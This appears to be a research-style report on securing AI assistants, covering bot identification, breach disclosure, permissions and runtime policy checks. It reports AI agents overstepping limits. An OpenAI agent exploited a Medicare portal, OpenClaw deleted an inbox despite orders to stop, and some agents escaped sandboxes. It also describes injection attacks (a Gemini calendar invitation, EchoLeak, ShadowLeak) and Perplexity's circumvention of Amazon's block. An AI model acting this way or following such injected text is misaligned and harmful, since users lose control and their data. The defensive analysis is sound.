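Staufer and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, only one of the 30 products in their index signed its requests. That product was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges. Six presented themselves as ordinary browsers by using Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses. Browser Use even advertised that its assistant could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

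For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented default for telling either users or third parties that they were dealing with AI. Some of these products may disclose it without documenting that they do. Business platforms generally left the decision to the companies that deploy their assistants, so whether the recipient of a message is told depends on a company that may never have considered the question.

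### Amazon and Perplexity

The longest-running dispute about identification concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in assistant can shop in the user's Amazon account. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, which could make it difficult for customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet operating inside customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the assistant, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

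Amazon compares shopping assistants to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept it when a restaurant refuses to work with them. It argues that Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection and that Amazon cannot manage this risk if it cannot tell which visitors are assistants. It also complains that Comet gives customers a worse experience because it may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery.

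In Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Perplexity replies that user agents are "agents of the user" and so should not need the shop's permission. In court it compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Engadget notes that Amazon demonstrated its own shopping assistant, Buy for Me, in April 2025, so the two companies might become rivals.

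Amazon's weakest argument seems to be its complaint about customer experience. As Educated Guesswork observes, people who use Comet on Amazon have chosen to do so, and Amazon's search results contain paid placements that many shoppers would gladly skip. The essay accepts that prompt injection is a danger but doubts that it is worse for Amazon than the security holes that browser makers regularly patch. Its defense of the Chrome string as common practice is only partly convincing, because Vivaldi's string misleads a site about the brand of browser, whereas Comet's also makes it harder to tell whether a person or a model is clicking. It is even harder to explain getting around a block within a day as a matter of compatibility.

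The courts have so far decided a different question, because Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal law against hacking) and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity on March 9, 2026 to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, paused the order eight days later. The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on August 4.

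The judges' reasoning depended on the path the data takes. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user, with the help of a tool, was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

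Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork says this dependence is incidental, since Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's machine. But it also warns that traffic from a user's computer need not reflect the user's wishes, because a company could send the browser commands that nobody requested. Both points suggest that the route the data takes is a poor guide to who is responsible. The ruling may also offer little protection to products built differently. According to Cooley, an AI company could still be liable if it had more control over the assistant or if its servers contacted the website directly. OpenAI may well be liable under this reasoning, because each of its dots has a cloud computer and browser.

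On September 10, the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see them. Whether a shop's terms of use can force an assistant to identify itself is still undecided.

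### What openness costs the user

An assistant that identifies itself is easy for websites to block. In November 2025, Amazon added two of OpenAI's programs to its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches live information when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) cites an OpenAI working paper in which such programs help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. The file is a request with no legal force, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes. It stops only programs that check it for their own name and comply, so an assistant that presents itself as Chrome can keep shopping. EMARKETER connects the block with Amazon's advertising revenue, and a shop that earns money from ads has a motive to exclude assistants even if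 they are safe.

Identifying an assistant can also reduce privacy. Once a website knows that a customer uses an assistant, it can record this and perhaps show that customer different prices. A dishonest site could show instructions only to assistants, so that no human visitor would see them. If someone relies on an assistant because of a disability, identifying it could reveal something about their health. Educated Guesswork argues from the wider principle that people don't need a site's permission to browse with assistive technology.

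Website owners also have legitimate reasons to identify assistants. If a hidden instruction makes one company's assistant place the same odd order from a thousand accounts, a shop that can recognize that assistant's traffic can hold the orders and warn the company. The shop needs to know which assistant placed the orders and whom to contact, but not the user's instructions or reasons. A signed request can provide roughly this information. When a customer is logged in and buying something, the shop already knows who they are, so naming the assistant reveals relatively little and could prevent a good deal of harm. The trade-off between privacy and preventing harm is different for someone reading public pages about an illness or a divorce, because the site may not already know who they are.

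It would therefore be reasonable to expect assistants to identify themselves when they log in or buy things, but not when they only read. However, if assistants had to identify themselves and websites could block them without limit, every large shop could choose which assistants its customers may use, and the companies that make assistants would have a strong incentive to disguise them again.

### Notice after harm

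When an assistant has already done damage, the people affected need to know quickly enough to contain it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The agent was not a household assistant, and OpenAI found the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work.

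Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws its timeline from the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's account. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a private account or password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. On September 10, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. They notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

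The government waited 84 days for the email. For roughly 58 of those days OpenAI did not know what had happened, and only closer monitoring of its own agents would have shortened that period. It then chose to wait about 26 more days. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A complete account is useful, but an agency can fix the vulnerability and search its records for other intruders with little more than a date, the affected page and a description of the method. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government was responsible for a further delay, because it took 11 days after reading the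 email to ask for details.

If OpenAI's software had signed every request the agent sent, the portal's operators could have used their records to identify the company from the first day, provided that they had kept the signatures and someone had checked them. The email might also have been handled faster if it had gone to a security team instead of a general inbox.

Private individuals are in a weaker position than a government. Suppose the tenant's assistant forwards the landlord's bank details to a stranger while arranging the boiler repair. The action log would contain the message, but the tenant may never open it, and the provider may not notice one wrong email among millions. The landlord, who has the most to lose, has no access to the log and may not know an assistant was involved.

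## How restricted access limits the damage from a compromised assistant

The tenant's assistant was able to forward the landlord's bank details only because it could both read them and write to a stranger. A user or company can remove one of those abilities before a task starts. An attacker can still deceive the model just as easily, but gains less by doing so.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, advises companies to plan as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The article cites tests in which human attackers got past all 12 prompt injection defenses they tried. It compares planning for a compromised model to a change in ordinary computer security about ten years ago, when companies stopped trying to keep out all malicious software and concentrated on limiting how far it could spread.

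### Connected apps

The simplest restriction is to leave an app unconnected. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a dot works across the apps its user chooses to connect, so a compromised dot has no direct way into a banking app that its user never connected. It can still misuse every connected app and may be able to use some of them to get into others. For example, many websites send password-reset links by email, so an assistant with a browser and full access to a mailbox might get into a shop account that its user never connected.

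*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) shows how connecting an assistant to household devices can increase the damage an attacker can do. The researchers tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts. The assistants could read a user's calendar and email and operate household devices through Google Home. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with instructions for the model in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title became part of the model's input. After another ordinary message from the user, Gemini switched on the boiler, turned on the lights or opened the windows. The attacker needed only a laptop, moderate computer skills and the user's email address.

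Google had tried to keep these functions apart. One component handled the calendar and another handled the home, and neither could start the other. But both sent their results to the same central model, which had permission to use either, and the text of the invitation reached that model in the calendar component's results.

Nassi and colleagues rated the danger with a method adapted from the car industry. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attack requires, and severity as the worst of four scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Of their 14 scenarios, 13 were "very likely", so the differences in risk came almost entirely from what the assistant could access. Opening the windows was a critical risk because a burglar could climb in or somebody could photograph the user at home. Operating the boiler or the lights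 was a high risk. Deleting a calendar event was a medium risk because the user can easily restore it.

The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, although its list puts 10 of 14 in that range, or 71%. The exact share doesn't matter much, because the researchers chose which scenarios to include.

If the user had disconnected the windows from Gemini, the invitation could not have opened them, and the calendar would have worked as before. Disconnecting the windows would not have prevented some of the other scenarios. In one, an Android phone started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. Preventing that would have required a restriction on launching other apps. A calendar setting that adds invitations only from known senders would have made the compromise itself less likely, but people with a motive to spy on someone often include a spouse, boss or former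 friend, who may be known senders.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, improving its handling of suspicious links, and adding software that looks for injected instructions. It says these defenses reached all users before the study came out. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

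Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of technical defenses would reduce every risk to medium or lower. Opening the windows would remain a medium risk because the defenses would make the attack unlikely but an open window no less dangerous. They did not test this estimate by attacking a defended assistant.

### Read access without write access

Many services let a user grant an assistant permission to read data but not to change it. An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can find a plumber's invoice but cannot delete it or reply to it. If an attacker takes over the assistant, the mailbox stays intact, but the assistant can still read all of it. The contents stay private only if the assistant has no way to send text elsewhere.

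The ways data can leave an assistant can be hard to recognize. In January 2025, the company Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could read an employee's email and files but could not send email. An outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve that email together with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then contained a link to an outside image, with confidential data in its address. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

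Microsoft had defenses against several of these steps. One filter looked for injected instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved websites limited where images could come from. The attack got past all of them. The website list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could fetch material from unlisted addresses.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and reported no known attacks on customers.

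Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. With that restriction, however, Copilot would also miss a relevant email from a new client. Giving Copilot access to fewer files would have made any leak smaller, because an assistant can leak only what it can read. The two researchers based these arguments on the published details of the attack and did not reproduce it or test their remedies.

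*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns about assistants that can access private data, read material from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and one proposal is never to allow all three at once. For an email assistant, the brief suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, limiting access to part of the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. A compromised assistant could still send an approved recipient something embarrassing, such as an email telling the user's employer about a medical appointment.

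EchoLeak shows that the ability to communicate is the hardest of the three to rule out. An administrator who saw that Copilot had no tool for sending email could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it could not send data out.

### Tokens, passwords and open sessions

When a user connects an app, the assistant's software usually receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends to the app with each request. The token has a scope, which is the list of operations it allows, and often an expiry time. For example, a token might only allow reading a calendar for one hour. Until the token expires, a compromised assistant can do everything within its scope, and software can copy a large number of emails in less than an hour. Expiry mainly helps against later misuse, because a token that an attacker steals today will not work next month.

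A developer can also store the token where the model cannot read it. An OpenAI developer guide shows a token stored in a vault and tied to the address of the one tool server it is for. McKerchar describes an arrangement in which the model calls a tool by name, and a separate program fetches the secret, adds it to the request and returns only the result. A compromised model then has no secret to reveal. But if the model can still choose where the request goes, it may send the request and the secret to an attacker's server.

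McKerchar therefore recommends fixed tools for the most sensitive services. Ordinary software sets the address and format of each request, and the model chooses only which tool to use and a few inputs. The assistant can no longer improvise, because a developer has to define a tool for every new service. A compromised assistant can still misuse a fixed tool. For example, it can request a payment through a tool that holds a bank password without having the password itself.

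Password managers can give consumers similar protection. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) draws on OpenAI's help pages to describe how dots use logins saved in the password manager 1Password. When a dot needs to sign in, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. The user can instead type the password into a separate form, which sends it to the browser and not to the model. Neither method protects a password that someone pastes into the chat.

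1Password says that Claude stops reading the page while the password manager fills in a login, and resumes only after the password and any one-time code have gone to the website. The company also says these credentials never pass through Anthropic's systems.

These designs protect the password well, which is important if the user reuses it on other sites, but they do much less to protect the account. After one approval, a dot stays signed in until the session expires. Notebookcheck, reporting on an earlier version of the feature in August 2026, noted that the session remains on a computer at OpenAI. An attacker who takes over the dot during that time is already inside the account and does not need the password.

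OpenAI reduces this risk by leaving the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the user. A compromised dot might still read old orders and private messages, or change a delivery address. The user can end the session early by clearing the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings, but may not remember two months after approving a login that it is still open.

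The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode that some developers offer, in which an assistant acts without the user's credentials. This suits tasks that need no login, such as comparing dishwasher prices. An attacker could still make the assistant recommend a bad dishwasher, but could not use it to order one from the user's account.

### Isolated computers and website lists

Running an assistant on an isolated computer keeps it away from files and programs it was never meant to touch. A compromised dot, for instance, cannot directly access the family photos on its user's laptop, because it runs in the cloud. Other products run on the user's device inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use. McKerchar warns that many products leave the sandbox off by default, and that agents have sometimes escaped from one, either because they were told to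 or because they could not finish a task inside it. The article generally prefers remote machines, which are more thoroughly separated from the user's own.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect the accounts an assistant needs for its work. An assistant with access to a mailbox can misuse that mailbox from any computer. Running the assistant on a remote machine may also make a leak harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. Because OpenAI's servers would send the data, the leak might not appear in the user's browser or in monitoring software on an employer's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no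 public evidence of any victims.

A list of approved websites limits where an assistant can go. One setting for a dot's browser makes it ask before opening each new site, and another, which OpenAI does not recommend, lets it open any site. If the user approves only a supermarket and a railway company, a compromised assistant cannot directly visit the attacker's page. It might still post private data publicly on an approved site, perhaps in a product review. EchoLeak showed that one approved service that fetches outside pages can make the whole list ineffective.

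Some developers block certain addresses instead of entire sites. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop an assistant from automatically opening a web address that is not already publicly indexed. An address that an attacker invents to carry someone's data is unlikely to be in any index, whereas a newspaper article usually is. This restricts the assistant less than a strict list of allowed sites, which makes open-ended research nearly impossible. For example, a dot looking for a cheaper internet provider has to visit companies its user has never heard of.

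### Spending caps and signed mandates

A spending cap sets a maximum loss from payments, but it has to apply to total spending over a period. A limit of $50 per payment still lets a compromised assistant spend $5,000 in a hundred payments. Even a monthly cap of $50 could allow a loss of $600 over a year if nobody notices. Caps are more dependable when a bank or card company enforces them, because they then hold even if the assistant's software fails.

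Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can specify who gets paid and for what. It uses mandates, which are digital records that the user signs cryptographically to authorize a purchase. In its "human present" mode, the user approves one specific order.

The assistant first assembles the order. The merchant signs it to guarantee delivery, according to PayPal. The assistant then passes the order to a screen run by ordinary software with no AI agent in it, which the payments company Eco calls a "trusted surface". The screen shows the user the details and collects their signature. The resulting payment mandate contains a hash of that exact order. The organization that holds the user's payment details checks the mandate and issues a payment credential. Before taking the money, the merchant checks that the order matches the one it created.

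If a compromised assistant replaces a $40 kettle with a $400 camera after the user has signed the order, the order's hash no longer matches the signed one and the payment should fail. This check doesn't help if the assistant puts the camera in the order from the beginning and the user signs without reading it.

In the "human not present" mode, the user signs a set of conditions and the assistant buys something later. The conditions might be one pair of walking boots in size 42 for no more than $120. A compromised assistant could then order poor boots from the attacker's shop for $119.99, and the signed record would show that the user had authorized the purchase. The user could prevent this by naming the brand and two or three acceptable shops, but would have to do most of the shopping first to know which ones to name.

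AP2 protects a purchase only if the merchant and the payment companies support it. Groups within FIDO, an industry association for sign-in standards, are to continue work on the specification. An overview of AP2 lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition, so a mandate may not cover the plumber's invoice for some time.

### A worked example

A simple formula gives the worst case for a set of permissions:

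Expected loss = chance of compromise × total loss from all actions within reach

The worst case assumes that an attacker who gets in will do everything the assistant can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of compromise is 1% a month and that a leak of the user's mail would cost $3,000, payments to the attacker $5,000, and a burglary through an unlocked front door $10,000.

| What the assistant can do | Mail leak | Payments | Door lock | Total within reach | Expected monthly loss |
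|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to anyone, make payments, unlock the door | $3,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 | $180.00 |
| Write to anyone, spend up to $50 a month | $3,000 | $50 | $0 | $3,050 | $30.50 |
| Write only to existing contacts, spend up to $50 a month | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $0.50 |

The chance of compromise is 1% in every row, so the entire reduction in expected loss comes from limiting what the attacker can do afterwards. A better model that halved the chance of compromise but kept full access would only reduce the expected loss to $90.

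These restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can no longer let the plumber in while the user is at work. It also can't pay the $240 invoice, which is above the cap, or write to a new plumber for a quote. By the formula, access to the lock costs $100 a month in expected losses, payments above $50 cost $49.50, and writing to strangers costs $30. A user who would happily pay $30 a month to have somebody else collect quotes should perhaps keep that permission. Somebody who cannot easily get to the door might value the remote lock at more than $100.

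The $0.50 figure holds only if limiting mail to existing contacts stops the leak completely. That assumption is optimistic after EchoLeak, because data can leave by routes other than email. If the rule stopped nine leaks out of ten, the expected loss would be $3.50, seven times as high. The chance of compromise may also change with the permissions. An assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders is exposed to fewer hidden instructions, so that restriction reduces both parts of the formula.

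Nobody knows the real chance for a typical household. McKerchar notes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The ratio between the rows does not depend on this chance. At 0.1%, every expected loss is a tenth as large, and the least restricted assistant's expected loss is still 360 times that of the most restricted one.

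A loss that looks acceptable on average can still be more than a household could bear. A 1% monthly chance adds up to about 11% over a year, and a family without insurance might reasonably disconnect the lock even if it is worth more than $100 a month to them. The formula also omits other people's losses unless somebody adds them. For example, a leak of the tenant's mail would harm the landlord, who had no say in what the tenant connected.

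### Harm within the limits

An attacker can do damage with permissions that look harmless. A compromised assistant that can only edit a calendar could still delete the entry for a job interview. Nassi and colleagues rated the impact of such a deletion as minor because the user can reverse it. But the user has to notice in time, and someone who relies on an assistant to keep their calendar may not.

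Permissions also accumulate over time. A user might connect a mailbox in March to find an invoice, approve web browsing in June to plan a holiday, and add a folder of tax documents in November. Each decision makes sense for its own task. But by December, the assistant can read private documents, receive email from strangers and open web pages, although the user never decided to allow all of that together. Permissions that expire would prevent some of this. A periodic review would also help if the settings page shows what the permissions allow in combination, not just a list of apps.

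Add-ons can widen an assistant's reach less visibly. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an assistant a new kind of job. One skill was described as tracking periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer, but its instructions also directed the assistant to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. The researchers' software found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, almost 10%, did more than some user tasks required.

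That share may be somewhat too high. The software had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 94.53% on 200 hand-labelled skills, but half of those were known offenders. Most skills in the marketplaces seem to be clean, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the software flags there. Not all of the 6,590 were malicious, since a careless developer can produce the same behavior with overly broad instructions.

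### Tasks that need broad access

Some jobs are hard to do with little access. A dot that looks for savings on household bills has to read the bills, visit unfamiliar websites and write to companies, so it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions only for a specific task and withdrawing them immediately afterwards, but concedes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. McKerchar reports that companies have abandoned trial projects because the restrictions left their agents unable to do anything worthwhile.

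Nassi and colleagues advise users to cut an assistant's permissions to the minimum, but they don't think safety should depend on this, because most users are not security experts and may not understand what they are granting. In their view, good security makes a function safe to use instead of switching it off. This is a fair criticism of products that leave customers to work through a long page of settings. It is a weaker argument against restrictions in general, since a company can ship an assistant with narrow permissions and let users widen them. The researchers also estimate that attacks on the windows would remain a medium risk after all their technical defenses, whereas an assistant with no connection to the windows cannot open them.

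Dividing a job between two assistants can preserve some of the usefulness. One could read the bills without web access, while the other searched for offers without access to the bills. This works only if very little passes between them. In the Gemini study, the calendar component passed the attacker's text to the central model as part of an ordinary answer. If the searching assistant could return only a company name and a monthly price in a fixed form, an attacker would have much less room for instructions, though a false price would still get through.

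Permissions granted before a task also have limits, because whether an action is appropriate can depend on the request. Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill that analyses a software project and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is part of the job if the user asked to share it, but it discloses the project to somebody else if the user only wanted a summary on the screen. A permission granted in advance, whether it allows or forbids outside messages, will be wrong for one of these requests.

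## Enforcing limits while a task is running

Some limits can only take effect once a task is under way because they depend on what the user asked for, such as whether the assistant may send a report to an outside address. These limits can be instructions to the model or rules in the harness. Instructions are weaker, partly because they can drop out of the model's input during a long task.

### An instruction that disappeared

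In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent called OpenClaw work through her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", according to a post that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes.

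The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, and her instruction was probably left out of the summary. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, since few users know that compaction exists.

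In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in 100 sessions with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

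The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules. No model broke a rule that was still in its input. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of local rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Most limits a household would set are local rules. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models often refuse requests that violate these norms without being told to.

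Chen used deliberately short summaries, so the rate may be lower in products that keep more text. But the same kind of loss happens in real use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in recorded coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Developers can prevent much of this loss by putting a rule in the system message, which many harnesses do not compact. In Chen's test, nothing was lost from rules placed there.

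A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent at a simulated airline service desk, with the company's written policy in the system message and nobody attacking the agent. Of the agent's calls that changed something, such as a booking, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the policy's confirmation clause. When the harness checked each call against rules drawn from the same policy, the share fell to 2.6%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one would probably have followed the policy better.

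A harness rule requiring Yue's approval for every deletion would have stayed in force no matter how often the model's input was summarized, because the harness stores its rules outside that input. Similarly, a stop button in the harness can block all further tool calls without the model's cooperation. Yue's stop commands needed that cooperation because they were just more text for the model.

### Rules on individual tool calls

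Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the name and inputs of every tool call. In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own account on the messaging service Slack, which is called "alice". One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. By the time the assistant reads it, Progent has a rule for Slack that amounts to this:

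`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice", otherwise return an error`

When a call arrives, Progent finds the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The policy has no rule allowing `send_email`, so the attempt to forward the inbox fails. The model receives an error message and a reminder of the user's task, then posts the summary to Slack. The check doesn't use a model, so persuasive wording in an email cannot change the result.

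The rules differ from task to task, and somebody still has to write them. Progent has a model draft them from the user's request, before the model reads anything an attacker could have written. The model then proposes revisions as the task proceeds. For example, it can add the Slack tool only after reading the list of tasks, and limit the recipient to "alice" only after looking up the account name.

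An attacker's text might influence these revisions, so ordinary software compares each one with the existing policy. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient meets this condition, but adding permission to send email does not, so the user must approve it, either directly or through a setting they have chosen. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

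The usual test for such defenses is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated services with 97 realistic tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 629 security test cases. In a security test, the assistant works on an ordinary task, but some of the data its tools return contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to a particular account. Software then checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Both results matter because a defense that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but let the assistant complete almost no tasks.

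With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% across all four areas. In that test, Shi and colleagues had it approve every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Yu and colleagues later reran Progent on the 16 banking tasks with a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B. They compared it with their own system, NOMOS, which takes its rules from a written policy instead of from each request.

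| Test | Attack success, without and with the defense | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, original test, all areas | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, rerun, banking only | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking only | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The makers of a competing system conducted the rerun, and 16 tasks are too few for precise estimates. Progent's loss of 16.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 31.2, and the difference between the two systems on unattacked tasks could be due to chance. In 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, the user had asked the assistant to pay a bill without naming the payee's account. Progent therefore had no account to limit the payment to, and the attacker's account number got through.

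A request to pay the plumber's invoice has this problem. NOMOS handles it with a rule that money may go only to payees the user named or has paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker. But in one of the banking tasks, the correct account number appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment too. A household using this rule would have to enter each new plumber's details by hand. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the rule also let the assistant send the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before. The attacker gained nothing, but the user lost the money.

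### Rules on combinations of actions

An assistant that reads private email and sends a message to a new address can leak the mailbox, even though each action is harmless by itself. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He warned in June 2025 that an assistant with all three is easy to trick into sending private data to an attacker, as Krebs on Security reports.

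Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. The lethal trifecta is only about stolen data, but the Rule of Two also covers an assistant that pays a fraudster or deletes files, because it counts changing things as a risk.

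A user can apply either idea before a task by leaving an app unconnected. During a task, the harness applies it by recording what the assistant has accessed in that session. The assistant could read private documents in one session and write to a stranger in a new session that contains none of the documents' text. If it read both private documents and a stranger's web page in the same session, the harness would block outgoing messages or ask the user first. This approach is difficult to apply to an inbox because a single email from a stranger can be both private and untrusted, so the harness would have to ask the user about almost every reply.

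*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system sets rules that the programs running on it cannot change. Each tool, database and agent has fixed labels. As the assistant works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information has moved between them, and the rules specify which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. In one of the paper's examples, guests can leave messages for the owner of a smart home. A rule for that home could block any path from a guest's message to the tool that opens the front door, but still let the assistant read the message aloud.

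SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On two other sets of tasks, it completed about as many as an unprotected agent, but these results do not show how much ordinary AgentDojo work its rules would have blocked. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when an attacker prompts it to. OpenClaw deleted Yue's email without any attacker, so a rule that detects paths from untrusted sources might not have applied.

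Rules against combinations of actions block only the combinations that somebody has listed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test that simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the first legitimate one. The test is hard because the model has no chance to resist. Four of the remaining failures, or 22%, happened because the policy did not list the pair of actions as forbidden.

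### Following the data

A third method tracks where each piece of data came from. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two models so that the model deciding what to do never reads anything a stranger could have written.

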